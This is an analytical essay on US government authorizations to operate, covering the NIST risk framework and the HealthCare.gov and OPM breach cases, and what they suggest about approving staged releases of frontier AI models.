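# What government authorization to operate teaches about approving the release of frontier AI models

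## What an authorization to operate is, and how AI models come to be released

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a written decision by a senior US government official to let a federal information system run and to accept the security risk that remains. The system can be almost anything that holds data, from a payroll database to the software on a ship. The official who signs, called the authorizing official, answers for the decision afterwards. The risk left once safeguards are in place is called residual risk, and the official is mostly deciding whether to accept it, since nobody expects it to be zero. Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available, also have to decide when other people may use their models and which risks to leave outstanding. They usually make that decision several times for each model.

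### Where the requirement comes from

The top layer of the law is FISMA, the name for both the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 and the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which replaced it in 2014. Its core section, *Federal agency responsibilities* in the U.S. Code, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information, including on systems that contractors run for it, in proportion to the harm that a breach or an outage could do. Senior officials must assess the risks to the systems under their control, reduce those risks cost-effectively "to an acceptable level" and test the safeguards periodically. Although a lot of paperwork has grown out of the section, it does not require anyone to sign anything.

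The signature requirement comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies manage money and information. OMB's *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), or Circular A-130, requires agencies to name senior federal officials, who must authorize a system before it goes into service, based on an explicit acceptance of risk. Agencies need not apply the circular to national security systems, which have their own directives, though OMB encourages them to.

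The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department, wrote the procedure. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37 Revision 2, 2018) is formally a guideline, but OMB requires agencies to follow it, with some latitude about how.

Little of this has changed recently. The U.S. Code as of March 2026 lists no amendment to the FISMA section after 2018, and NIST's publication record as of May 2026 lists nothing after the final text of December 2018. In June 2025 the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) amended an earlier order on federal cybersecurity. OMB is due to revise Circular A-130 within three years of that order, by 2028, according to a timeline of deadlines from the consultancy Baker Tilly. The Pentagon announced its own risk management scheme in 2025.

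The terms for authorization have changed more than the idea has. OMB first set security controls for federal computer systems in 1978 and put them into an appendix to Circular A-130 in 1985. At the time, people in the field called the technical evaluation of a system "certification" and management's approval based on it "accreditation". NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, published a guideline on both in 1983. In the 1990s OMB rewrote the appendix to incorporate the Computer Security Act of 1987, and required managers to authorize each system in writing and renew the approval at least every three years. NIST's first SP 800-37, published in 2004, still had "accreditation" in its title, but the *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010) did not. OMB then asked for a way to authorize systems continuously, and *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing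 Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) provided one. The 2018 revision of SP 800-37 included that guidance.

### The seven steps

The framework's steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Suppose, for example, that a federal agency has built a database of two million benefit claims, with names, Social Security numbers and bank details, and wants to open it to its staff on April 1.

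To prepare, the agency assigns roles and decides how much risk it will tolerate before considering a particular system. It needs an authorizing official and a system owner, the official whose office builds or runs the database and who will request the authorization. To categorize the database, the owner considers how much harm would follow if someone leaked the records, altered them or knocked the system offline, and rates the impact low, moderate or high. Under OMB guidance, systems holding personal data should generally rate moderate or high for confidentiality. The owner rates this one moderate. Each rating has a baseline, a starting list of safeguards that NIST calls controls. The owner selects controls from the baseline and justifies any change to the list in writing. Then the owner implements the controls and describes in the security plan how each works.

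Next comes the assessor, the person or team that tests the safeguards and reports to the authorizing official. How independent the assessor has to be is for the authorizing official to determine, within whatever law and policy require. In the invented case the assessor finds one serious weakness. Every night a program exports all the claims, unencrypted, to a shared server that 400 employees can open. There are also four moderate findings:

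- Staff review the access logs monthly, where the security plan calls for weekly.
- Two servers are behind on security patches.
- Nobody has ever tried to restore the database from its backups.
- The accounts of people who leave the agency stay open for about a week.

### The package, and who may sign for it

The owner now assembles the authorization package. NIST asks for an executive summary, the security plan (and a privacy plan if the system holds personal data), the assessor's report, and a plan of action and milestones (a dated list of known weaknesses still to be fixed). The official can ask for more, such as a contingency plan.

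Under the rules for these documents, when the owner repairs a weakness, the assessor retests it and adds the new result to the report without removing the original finding. When the official accepts a weakness, the finding also stays in the report, and the agency continues to monitor it. Under OMB's instructions, the plan of action is for weaknesses "not associated with accepted risks", so someone who reads the package a year later should be able to tell which weaknesses the agency meant to repair and which it had accepted.

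The authorizing official typically controls the system's budget or runs the part of the agency that depends on it. At the Medicare and Medicaid agency, CMS, this is the chief information officer. The official can delegate nearly all the work to a designated representative, including the reading and negotiating, but must personally make the decision and sign it. NIST also has the official consult whoever oversees risk for the whole agency because, a footnote explains, officials with a narrow view may accept risks for the entire organization without fully understanding them. If the system holds personal data, the agency's senior privacy official also reviews the package, and the head of the agency decides if the two officials cannot agree.

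A contractor can be the assessor but never the authorizing official. OMB restricts that role to federal personnel, and NIST describes it as an inherent function of the US government. Neither explains why at length, but the reason is easy to infer. Anyone competent and sufficiently independent can do the technical work of finding out that 400 people can open a file. But deciding to leave two million claimants exposed to that risk for a while commits the agency, and the claimants have no say. Congress made the agency head responsible for such harm even when a contractor operates the system, and OMB repeats that hiring a service provider does not shift that responsibility.

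The official also authorizes something narrower than a piece of software. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that the process evaluates people, procedures and technology together, in one system for one mission. An agency that deploys the same program for a different mission, with different staff, currently needs a separate ATO. According to Carroll, program managers and vendors commonly mistake an existing approval for a blanket one. Her brief mostly criticizes the process as slow and duplicative. *Stewards of Mission Risk* (2026), by Stempfley, Letteer and Sienkiewicz, all former defense or Marine Corps officials, defends the role. It calls the authorizing official "a mission-risk executive" and disputes the common view of the job as a bureaucratic signature.

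### What the official can decide

NIST recognizes four types of decision. An official can grant an authorization to operate, a common control authorization for safeguards that many systems share, or an authorization to use, or can deny authorization. In an authorization to use, the official relies on a package that another organization has already put together. This is a form of reciprocity, and the cloud program FedRAMP depends on it.

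An official can either authorize or deny a new system like the benefits database, but the terms of an authorization can vary widely. Every ATO has terms and conditions, and an end date unless the system is under ongoing authorization. The official can cap the number of users, restrict the hours, switch off functions or require more logging, and can change the end date at any time if the system starts to look worse. A brief authorization for testing in live conditions used to be called an "interim authority to test", but is now issued as a short-term ATO.

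An official denies authorization when the risk is unacceptable and no immediate step can reduce it enough. A new system then stays off. A system that is already running stops all activity, which presumably makes denial much harder to decide on. An official can also rescind an authorization when the owner violates policy or the terms of the approval, and failing to maintain the monitoring program may be sufficient grounds.

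In the case of the database, the official could refuse to sign, and claims would stay on the old system. She could wait to sign until the owner has encrypted the export and the assessor has retested it, which is the obvious choice if the repair takes two weeks, but much less obvious if it takes four months and the old system keeps crashing. She could sign for three years and put all five findings on the plan of action. NIST sets no severity of finding at which an official must refuse, so the framework allows this, provided she is ready to defend it. Or she could sign for a short period with conditions.

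Suppose she does the last of these. A template memo, the IRS's *Authorization to Operate / Attestation of Security Assessment*, has a section headed "risk acceptance", in which the official confirms having reviewed the assessment results and finds the risk to agency operations, assets or individuals acceptable. With the other items that NIST asks for, hers might read like this:

> To the system owner, Benefits Claims Database: I have reviewed the security plan, the assessment report of March 3 and the plan of action and milestones. The nightly export leaves unencrypted claim records on a shared server. Even under the conditions below, anyone who misuses or steals one of the nine payment clerks' accounts could copy the whole file. I accept this risk to the agency and to claimants for three months. I also accept the delay in closing the accounts of departing employees. The database may operate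 from April 1 to June 30. Before it opens, you will close the server to everyone except the nine clerks. You will check the server's access log every day, encrypt the export by May 31, and correct the other three weaknesses by the dates in the plan of action. If anyone other than the clerks opens the file, or if you miss the May 31 deadline, I will review this authorization immediately.

The owner acknowledges these terms and has to carry them out, and the official has to keep checking that the owner does. The memo is a record that a particular person knew about the export and still let the system open, for a stated time and on stated terms, not a statement that the database is secure.

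### Ongoing authorization

An end date is a fairly crude safeguard, because a system can change the week after an official authorizes it. Under ongoing authorization, the agency replaces periodic re-approval with continuous monitoring of the controls, and the authorizing official makes new decisions as information comes in. OMB requires that the system already have an initial authorization, which in NIST's version rests on a complete review from scratch, and that the agency have a working program that monitors all the controls at suitable intervals. The old end date stands until the official signs a new decision to replace the original one. NIST says the switch is impractical where people still do a substantial part of the monitoring by hand.

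Two kinds of trigger lead the official to review the system again. A time trigger is an interval that the agency chooses, perhaps shorter for systems whose failure would do more harm. NIST's control, which CSF Tools' *CA-6* reproduces, leaves the frequency blank for the agency to fill in. When the interval ends, the official reads the current security information and decides whether the system may keep operating.

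An event trigger calls for an immediate review, regardless of the schedule. The agency defines the events in advance. NIST's examples include a newly discovered vulnerability, a rise in the number of findings, a significant change to the system or its surroundings, and a change in the supply chain. For the benefits database, the agency might have the official review the monitoring reports every quarter, and also on the day anyone finds a serious flaw in the database software.

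A change of authorizing official also counts as an event. The new official reads the package and, if satisfied with the risk, signs a new decision document and takes over responsibility for the risk. If not, the official can start a reauthorization or write new terms for the existing approval, but OMB does not allow the new terms to extend the original end date.

Reauthorization is the heavier procedure, used when an event such as a breach or a breakdown in monitoring pushes the risk above what the agency has said it will tolerate. The official can order a full new review or a narrower one of whatever went wrong, and then signs the authorization again.

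### How a frontier model reaches its users

Developers largely set their own stages for releasing an AI model, so the stages vary from company to company. A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, known as checkpoints, along the way. It then makes a series of release decisions, each of which lets a wider group use the model. The usual order is staff, then selected partners, then the public, and for some models, anyone who wants to download the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Many models stop partway, and developers of the strongest commercial models mostly don't release the weights. A company that specializes in open-weight models may go from staff use to downloads with very little in between.

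The developer has the least evidence about a model when staff start using it. It has scores on standard benchmarks and perhaps a first round of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Those tests may have used a checkpoint from before training finished. The training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests may be incomplete, and the filters that screen conversations for misuse may not be in place yet. Staff use produces more evidence, because employees use the model on the company's code and see where it fails or does something it shouldn't. Staff use also carries risks, especially when the model works as an agent, taking actions by itself with access to internal systems.

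Selected partners are either outside testers or customers with early access under contract. The testers, who include specialist nonprofits and government institutes, try to draw harmful behavior out of the model (called red teaming). By this stage the developer normally has a fuller set of capability tests and some first results on how well the safeguards hold, and it starts to get reports from people it does not employ. However, outside testers may have only days or weeks, and the version they get may differ from the one that ships. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before OpenAI launched it in March 2023, did not have the final model. Early customers supply logs and complaints from real work, but the developer chose them, and they are probably better behaved than the public.

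Public access usually means an app, or a programming interface that other companies build on, with the model still on servers that the developer controls. The developer has more evidence on file before this decision than before any other. The file contains the final capability tests, tests of the safeguards, and the company's conclusion under its safety framework, which is its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards and who decides. Some developers add a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Much of the testing then appears in a system card, a report that the developer publishes alongside the model. More evidence accumulates after launch, when a very large number of outsiders begin looking for prompts that get around the safeguards. Because the model runs on the company's servers, the company can watch for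 misuse, tighten a filter, close an account or take the model down.

Once the weights are out, the developer can do almost none of that. Anyone can copy the file, run it in private and retrain it until it stops refusing, so tests of the model as shipped cover only part of what matters. A developer can test for the rest by attacking its own model first. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to see how much a hostile user might get out of it. Developers can also release open weights in stages, to some extent. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the largest until November, while it watched for signs of misuse. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, but someone posted them on a public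 forum little more than a week later.

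## HealthCare.gov in 2013, launched with its security testing unfinished

HealthCare.gov is the website where people in most American states shop for health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It opened on October 1, 2013, and immediately struggled under heavy traffic. Four days before the launch, the head of the agency responsible for the site had signed an authorization to operate, although security testing was incomplete and the agency's security chief had recommended refusing it. Republicans in Congress investigated for much of the following year, so outsiders can follow the decision almost day by day, which is rare for an authorization to operate.

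The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), was the agency responsible for the site. The site's core system, the Federally Facilitated Marketplace, collected applicants' incomes and Social Security numbers and checked them with other agencies through a data hub. Tony Trenkle, the chief information officer of CMS, would normally have been the authorizing official. Teresa Fryer, the chief information security officer, oversaw the independent testing and advised him. The MITRE Corporation, a contractor, was the assessor. Henry Chao, Trenkle's deputy, managed the site's construction, and Marilyn Tavenner ran the agency.

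### September 3 to October 1

Trenkle did sign one authorization, on September 3. It covered only the modules for health plans and dental coverage, according to *Healthcare.gov* (2014), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Two high-risk findings were still open, and Trenkle accepted them because there was a plan to fix them. Under CMS's own guide, which was stricter than NIST's, officials were supposed to deny authorization while any high-risk finding was open. CMS later took those modules offline because it could not fix the problems before October 1.

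MITRE was meanwhile testing the part of the system that the public would use, and the testing went badly. At a January hearing, Fryer testified under oath that MITRE had to test different modules in different environments, that the test data came late, and that nobody tested the whole system from end to end (House Oversight Committee, *HHS’ Own Security Concerns About HealthCare.gov*, 2014).

On September 20 Fryer briefed Trenkle and two HHS officials, chief information officer Frank Baitman and security chief Kevin Charest. By her account, she recommended denying the authorization. Baitman remembered a video call in which Trenkle said that he and Fryer were uncomfortable with signing and would take the decision to Tavenner. Baitman told the deputy secretary of HHS, but did not consider it a red flag because Fryer did not run the site's day-to-day security.

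On September 23, CMS staff briefed Michelle Snyder, the chief operating officer. Fryer was not in the room and supplied only one slide, according to the House Oversight Committee's *CMS Officials Launched HealthCare.gov Against Warning of Agency's Top Cybersecurity Official* (2013), a release from the Republican majority. The committee's *Issa Challenges Sebelius on False, Misleading Statements on HealthCare.gov Security* (2014) reproduces the two high risks she listed, both described as "unknown". Nobody knew whether the site could withstand attacks meant to knock it offline, or what might be wrong with the controls that MITRE hadn't tested. Another slide recommended an interim ATO with a mitigation plan. Fryer later told investigators that this was not her recommendation and that she did not know whose it was.

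The next day she drafted a memo to Trenkle saying there was "no confidence that Personal Identifiable Information will be protected", but she never sent it. She explained that the memo belonged to the package Trenkle would ordinarily have received, and the decision was now going to Tavenner. That same day Tavenner gave a confident interview about the launch, according to AJMC's *CMS Administrator Touted HealthCare.gov on Eve of Troubled Rollout*.

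In a decision memo dated September 27, Chao and James Kerr, who ran Medicare health plan operations, told Tavenner that MITRE had been unable to test all the security controls in one complete version of the system. They wrote that this created a "level of uncertainty that can be deemed as a high risk", as ABC News' *Memo Warns of 'Security Risks' With Health Exchange* (2013) reported. Tavenner signed the memo, which allowed the marketplace to operate for six months.

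Three technical officials, including Fryer, signed a separate page acknowledging the level of risk. Fryer had drafted the wording, and she told investigators she had made clear that she was not agreeing to the launch. The page itself did not show whether she agreed.

MITRE's final report is dated October 11, ten days after the site opened, so Tavenner could not have read it before she signed. The testers had found 28 vulnerabilities, 19 of which were still open, according to the House Oversight Committee's *FACT SHEET* (2014), another majority document.

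### What the signers knew

Chao told investigators that he had not known about Trenkle's September 3 memo and was surprised that nobody had copied him on it. He said he would have mentioned the high-risk findings in the recommendation he signed for Tavenner if he had known of them. Nextgov's *HealthCare.gov launched with security risks, documents show* quotes him calling this "disturbing".

Leaving those findings out probably hid little about what was opening on October 1, if GAO is right that they belonged to modules that CMS took offline. But it is hard to excuse Chao for recommending that his boss authorize a system when he had not read the previous authorization for another part of it.

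It isn't clear who wrote the recommendation. Chao said that Fryer had written much of it. Fryer testified that Trenkle was drafting the risk decision memo and said she wrote only the acknowledgment page.

Trenkle's position is also unclear. Fryer said that he shared her concerns but never told her why he didn't sign. Representative Matt Cartwright, a Democrat, said at the January hearing that Trenkle had recommended going ahead once the extra protections were in place. Baitman thought Tavenner was the right person to accept the risk, since the project ran across parts of CMS that Trenkle did not control. That is a reasonable reading of NIST's framework. Still, when a congressman asked Baitman, Charest and Fryer, none of them could recall another ATO going to the head of an agency because both information officers had refused to sign.

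There is also no good evidence that Tavenner knew her security chief wanted a denial. Fryer, Baitman and Charest testified that they had not briefed her. Baitman assumed that someone at CMS had. Kathleen Sebelius, the secretary of HHS, told Congress in November that no one had suggested the risks outweighed the importance of moving forward.

Much of Fryer's account first became public in excerpts chosen by one party. Darrell Issa, the California Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, released what Roll Call's *Issa’s Quest Continues to Expose HealthCare.gov Security Gaps* (2013) called "selected portions" of her interview. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, complained in the committee Democrats' *Cummings Seeks Protocols to Safeguard Sensitive HealthCare.gov Documents* (2014) that Issa was releasing partial transcripts to promote "partisan narratives". In the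 committee Democrats' *Cummings Issues Statement Against Latest GOP Effort to Scare People Away* (2014), he pointed out that the September 24 memo was an unsent draft that did not account for the mitigation plan, and that Fryer had since praised the site's security measures.

Cummings was right about the memo, and Fryer testified that she was still checking the information in it. But her objection did not depend on the memo. In the excerpts the majority published, she said she still disagreed on September 27, with the mitigation plan in front of her. In January, under oath and questioned by members of both parties, she confirmed that she had recommended denial before the launch.

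### The conditions, and how well CMS met them

The authorization Tavenner signed required a dedicated security team, weekly progress reports, and a full security assessment within 60 to 90 days of the opening, according to CBS News' *HealthCare.gov had "inherent security risks" 4 days before launch*. Accounts differ on the frequency of routine testing. ABC News reported weekly tests, InformationWeek's *HealthCare.gov Faced Security Risks, Feds Were Told* reported daily ones, and Sebelius told Congress there was a mixture of the two. She also said that CMS would not sign a permanent authorization until it had satisfied the plan.

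A January 2014 letter to Tavenner, reproduced by Vote Smart (2014), objected that OMB does not recognize an "interim" authority to operate (ATO). This objection is mostly about the label, since a short-term ATO would have served the same purpose.

CMS seems to have kept to most of the terms. Fryer sat on the security team and testified that it met every week, and that CMS scanned the site's outward-facing servers weekly. The full assessment finished on December 18, 78 days after the site opened. It had turned up two high findings, one from an incident in November and one that the testers discovered around December 16. Fryer could not say whether either flaw had been there since October 1. No high finding was open when the assessment ended, and she told Congress that she would recommend a new authorization when the old one expired in March. She had objected in September that nobody knew how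 risky the system was, and the December test removed much of that uncertainty.

GAO's auditors were less satisfied. The September 27 memo had called for a full test of the marketplace, including all three major modules, but the December test covered only eligibility and enrollment. CMS had not finished building the other two modules. This left much of the required testing undone, though it mattered less to applicants because neither module was online when the site opened. Chao had told Congress in November that 30 to 40 percent of the system remained to be built, according to Nextgov's *Consultants warned administration about flawed HealthCare.gov business plan* (2013).

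GAO also found many problems in the parts that were running. When its report came out in September 2014, nearly a year after the launch, CMS was still not always enforcing strong passwords or installing patches consistently, and it had misconfigured an administrative network. The security plan covered 312 controls and enhancements, but for 125 of them it only named another system that was supposed to supply the protection. CMS officials told GAO they thought their plans were complete, but GAO thought such plans would make it hard for officials to make a fully informed judgment about the risk. That criticism applies to the decision to authorize the system as much as to its engineering. HHS agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations but disputed some of the facts behind three of them.

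Fryer, Baitman and Charest testified in January 2014 that no attack on the site had succeeded. But Charest counted 13 incidents that might have exposed personal information, and in a few of them the site had disclosed one person's details to someone else. The first break-in that officials made public came in July 2014, when an intruder put malicious software on a test server. Officials said the intruder took no consumer data.

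So if launching before security testing was finished was a gamble on security, it succeeded. That is weak evidence that the decision was good, because nobody at CMS could have estimated the odds in September.

### The October 1 date

A defender of the ATO process can make a decent case from this record. Tavenner needed a signed document to open the site, and the document had to state the risk. Because Fryer would not endorse the launch and Trenkle did not sign, the decision went to someone who could commit the whole agency, along with a mitigation plan and deadlines. CMS then ran most of the missing tests roughly on time. By the end of October, reporters had the memo, and Representative Mike Rogers had told Sebelius at a hearing that she had "accepted a risk on behalf of every user". Without the signature requirement, Fryer's warning might well have gone no further than a video call.

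There is little sign that anyone was prepared to refuse authorization. In July, Chao had reminded his team by email that he and Tavenner had both promised under oath to meet the October 1 launch date. At a November 2013 hearing, transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *Obamacare Implementation* (2014), he agreed that his "marching orders" were to have the system up by then. He said he had not asked why, and that a delay was not his decision to make. In their September 27 memo, Kerr and Chao called the unfinished testing "a risk that must be accepted and mitigated" to support the opening day. Taken literally, this left Tavenner to decide only how to mitigate the risk.

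CMS treated the states in much the same way. Each state needed CMS's permission to connect to the data hub. CMS let four states (Mississippi, Oklahoma, Utah and West Virginia) connect for 60 days even though they had not resolved the problems it found in their security documents. An official told GAO that CMS turned no state away because officials considered it critical that every state could connect. All four states later fixed their problems, and CMS said the problems had not caused any data to leak.

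CMS itself set October 1 as the start of the first enrollment period. Sebelius said the law required that date, but the statute required only that the marketplaces be running by January 1, 2014. But waiting for the full security test, which ended in mid-December, would have left people only about two weeks to enroll before the new year. A team working on an unopened site might have finished sooner, but probably not by much, given how far behind construction was.

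A smaller launch was also possible. On September 10, Baitman had suggested a limited "beta" opening at a meeting with CMS leaders, who answered that they were confident the system would be ready. He later said he was drawing on his private-sector experience and had no particular security problem in mind. According to the House Oversight Committee majority's report on the rollout, another HHS official, Bryan Sivak, had seen information about the system's readiness and recommended that the department "declare victory without fully launching". A phased opening would have exposed fewer people's records while MITRE finished its work, and would have at least nominally kept the October date.

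On this evidence, Fryer's dissent probably affected who signed and on what terms, but it did not change the launch date. Tavenner did not really control that date. The Associated Press, quoted in the majority's fact sheet, reported that it was Sebelius's decision, and Sebelius said that nobody had advised her to delay. Tavenner could still have refused to sign, but she would have broken her promise to Congress with four days to go, and Sebelius would have had to decide publicly whether to postpone the launch or overrule her.

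## The personnel office whose authorizations lapsed before the 2015 breach

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the US government's human resources agency. It keeps records on federal employees, and in the 2010s it also ran background investigations for security clearances. In 2015 it discovered that intruders had copied millions of these files. By then the authorizations for some of its most sensitive systems had expired, and its director had declined to switch the systems off. Officials at HealthCare.gov signed in a hurry to meet a launch date, whereas the deadline at OPM was the authorization's expiry date, and very little happened when it passed.

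### Eleven expired authorizations

OPM's major systems needed a new authorization every three years. In fiscal 2014, which ended that September, 21 of them came due and OPM finished ten. The other 11, out of 47 major systems in all, kept running without a valid authorization, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014). (An inspector general is an agency's in-house watchdog, and this one audits OPM's security every year.)

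Some of the 11 were among the most important systems OPM had. Two were support systems that hosted over 65 percent of the systems OPM operated itself. Two more belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The chief information officer's office had five, including both support systems. Even the inspector general's office co-owned one, a database for tracking audit recommendations. It held no personal information, according to the *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (2015), the congressional testimony of the assistant inspector general who ran the audits.

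OPM's authorization packages had been poor in 2010, but they improved so much that the auditors dropped the subject in 2012, and the ones they read in 2014 were still satisfactory. The main problem by then was that many of the offices that owned systems started the process too late or had not budgeted for the contractors they needed to complete it. The auditors thought a core cause was that owners faced no consequences for missing the date. They recommended that valid authorizations be part of every owner's performance standards and that the director consider shutting down any system without one.

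### The refused shutdown

The chief information officer's office replied to the shutdown recommendation in one sentence, saying that staff would keep authorizations current and ensure "no interruptions to OPM's mission and operations". Esser testified that OPM did not shut down any of the systems.

At a hearing on June 16, 2015, after OPM had disclosed the breach, its director, Katherine Archuleta, had to defend her decision to leave the systems on. The transcript, *OPM* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2016), shows the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, repeatedly asking her why she did so. She answered that the decision was hers and that she had to consider all of the agency's work and its other responsibilities for the data. PBS reported that she left the systems on because she was concerned a shutdown would interfere with the agency's mission. She also said that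 the intruders were already in the network when the recommendation to shut down the systems arrived.

Her first reason is serious, though she gave few details. Switching off the two support systems would have taken down roughly two thirds of what OPM operated. Her second reason can't have influenced the decision, because she conceded that OPM did not know about the intruders in November 2014. It detected them the following April.

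She also had options between leaving every system on and turning every system off. She could have shut down the less important systems, or restricted the sensitive ones until someone had assessed them. At the least, she could have put her decision in writing. A year later, the auditors wrote that she should formally document any decision to keep systems running when nobody had assessed their risks.

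### The blanket extension

In April 2015 Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, extended every authorization that had expired or would expire through September 2016. Up to 23 systems would go without a thorough assessment if this moratorium lasted, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2015).

Her office reasoned that OPM was about to move all its systems to a new technical environment, where each would need a new authorization anyway. It does seem wasteful to spend months assessing a system you are about to rebuild, but the auditors estimated that the move would take at least five more years, long enough for nearly two full rounds of authorization. OPM later scrapped the original plan, so many of the systems stayed where they were, without a valid authorization.

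The chief information officer's office called the extension a "risk-based" decision. The auditors replied that it could not have been, because nobody had assessed the risks. They seem to be right. OPM had adequately tested the security controls of only 30 of its 46 major systems that year, and it had not tested all of them in a single year for more than nine years. OPM was also not ready for ongoing authorization, since the auditors rated its monitoring program at the lowest of five levels.

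### The authorization sprint

Edwards (2016) reported in *Inspector General* that at least 18 systems still had no valid authorization by November 2016. OPM had meanwhile begun what it called an "authorization sprint". It planned to sprint for 30 days but took longer, and eventually worked through all 28 systems whose authorizations had expired.

The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management’s Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017) examined the results, focusing on OPM's main network, which many other systems relied on for their own security. OPM had hired an outside firm to assess the network and given it seven days for testing. The security plan the assessors received was about a year out of date and, they said, did not describe the system or its boundaries in enough detail. OPM put off testing several data centers. Staff explained in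 interviews how the controls worked, but the assessors did not have time to collect supporting evidence. They still found that 202 of the 334 controls they tested were unsatisfied or only partly satisfied.

OPM approved the network on September 12, 2016, for one year instead of the usual three, because the chief information officer's office knew the package had problems. OPM could not at first produce a plan of action and milestones for the network, and the one it eventually supplied covered 15 of the assessors' 66 findings. Across all 28 packages, 51 of the 336 documents the auditors expected were missing or out of date.

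OPM explained that the network was changing while the assessors tested it, because new data centers were opening and OPM was merging two other systems into it. It said it had decided that a second assessment would be necessary, and that the sprint was meant to reach an initial level of compliance. A one-year approval is a reasonable way to handle such a system if the signer knows roughly what is wrong with it. The auditors acknowledged that a senior official had now signed for every OPM system, accepting all of its security risks, but they concluded that gaps in the packages had kept those officials from making a reasonably informed decision. OPM had technically brought the number of unauthorized systems to zero, but it had not learned much of what it was supposed to learn by authorizing them.

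The summary of the OPM Office of the Inspector General's more recent *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) counts unmet controls rather than expired authorizations. It reports that 35 systems had more than 740 controls that were unmet or only partly met, while OPM had just 208 open items on its plans of action. The auditors treated the difference as a failure to track risks, though part of it may be harmless, because one item can cover several related weaknesses and accepted weaknesses stay off the plan. They rated OPM's security program at the second of five levels overall.

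### Whether valid authorizations would have stopped the intruders

The intruders got into 21.5 million background-check records, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Archuleta said the breach exposed the personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former employees. Biometric Update's *House oversight committee OPM breach report calls for zero trust model* reported that the intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. The background files held Social Security numbers and the results of clearance decisions. OPM kept such poor logs of its network that nobody will ever know everything the intruders took.

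Archuleta told a Senate hearing in June 2015 that she did not believe anyone at OPM was personally responsible. Nextgov's *OPM head touts cyber revamp, mum on who's to blame for breach* (2015) quotes her blaming the attackers and decades of underinvestment. She resigned in July, and Beth Cobert took over temporarily, according to CIO Dive.

*The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, concluded that the breach was preventable and counted the failure to keep authorizations current among the basic security lapses behind it. The auditors, who had complained about the authorizations for longer than anyone, were more careful. Esser told Congress that years of mismanagement had ultimately led to the breaches, but the OPM Office of the Inspector General wrote that November that even the most advanced network might have been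 unable to stop this attack. It also acknowledged that a system without an authorization is not necessarily insecure. Such a system is, however, much more likely to contain unnoticed weaknesses, because the authorization process nearly always turns up significant ones.

It isn't clear whether the breached systems were among the 11, because the 2014 audit grouped those 11 by owning office and did not name them. Two belonged to the background-investigations office, and the two support systems hosted most of what OPM ran, so some overlap is likely. But the Interior Department's chief information officer testified that the intruders had reached OPM data in one of Interior's data centers, and an OPM authorization might have had little effect on security there.

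The timing also weakens the case. Investigators traced the first signs of intruders to 2012, the year the auditors stopped worrying about OPM's authorizations. A second intruder got in on May 7, 2014, using credentials stolen from a contractor, according to SecurityWeek. The 11 authorizations came due at different times between October 2013 and September 2014, so some may still have been valid that day.

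Stolen credentials work best where a username and password are enough to log in. OMB had required agencies to add a government identity card to the login by the start of fiscal 2012. Most OPM workstations required the card by late 2014, but none of the 47 major applications did, Esser testified. The 36 applications with valid authorizations therefore lacked the protection most relevant to this attack. Current authorizations for the other 11 would probably have put the same weakness on a list of planned fixes. That might have led someone to fix it sooner, but it would not have kept anyone out in the meantime.

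Shutting down a system, by contrast, does keep intruders from logging in. According to the timeline in Krebs on Security (2016), the intruders took the background files in July and August 2014, the personnel records in December, and the fingerprints starting in March 2015. The auditors published their advice on November 12, 2014. Archuleta was therefore right that it came too late for the background files, arguably the worst loss, but it came before the personnel records and fingerprints were taken. Whether following it would have protected them depends on where they were stored and how quickly OPM could have acted.

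### Why the expiry dates had no force

The inspector general could only recommend a shutdown, and OMB required authorizations but left it to the agency to consider a shutdown, so the decision fell to Archuleta. Switching off the support systems would have stopped much of OPM's work that day, and everyone would have known it was her decision, whereas leaving them on might never have led to a breach. Most directors would probably have left them on too, and the system owners presumably knew that.

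The system owners had little reason to hurry, because they had to pay for the assessments out of their own budgets and faced no penalty for being late. The official who extended all the deadlines in 2015 ran the office that had owned five of the 11 overdue systems in 2014.

An expiry date therefore works only if someone can and will switch the system off. That gets harder as more people depend on the system, and it would presumably be just as hard for an AI model with many customers. A milder penalty might have been more credible. For instance, OPM could have barred new users or new connections from any system whose authorization had expired. The auditors suggested a still milder measure, holding system owners to the requirement in their performance reviews, and the chief information officer's office adopted it for its own project managers in fiscal 2015.

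Ten years after the breach, OPM launched a system for emailing the entire federal workforce without giving it an authorization of its own. The system was in place four days after new leaders arrived on January 20, 2025, and OPM later used it to ask employees every week what they had accomplished. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) found that managers had bypassed the authorization process, and compared the resulting weaknesses to those of a decade earlier.

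OPM replied that the email system was an outgrowth of its personnel database, and that the database's authorization covered it. Agencies often group related applications under one authorization, and Circular A-130 gives them a lot of freedom in drawing the boundaries. The auditors disagreed with OPM because the two systems had no permanent connection. Staff had exported names and addresses from the database to a file and emailed it to the specialist who sent the messages. The more important problem was that OPM had not properly selected or tested security controls for the email system more than six months after its launch.

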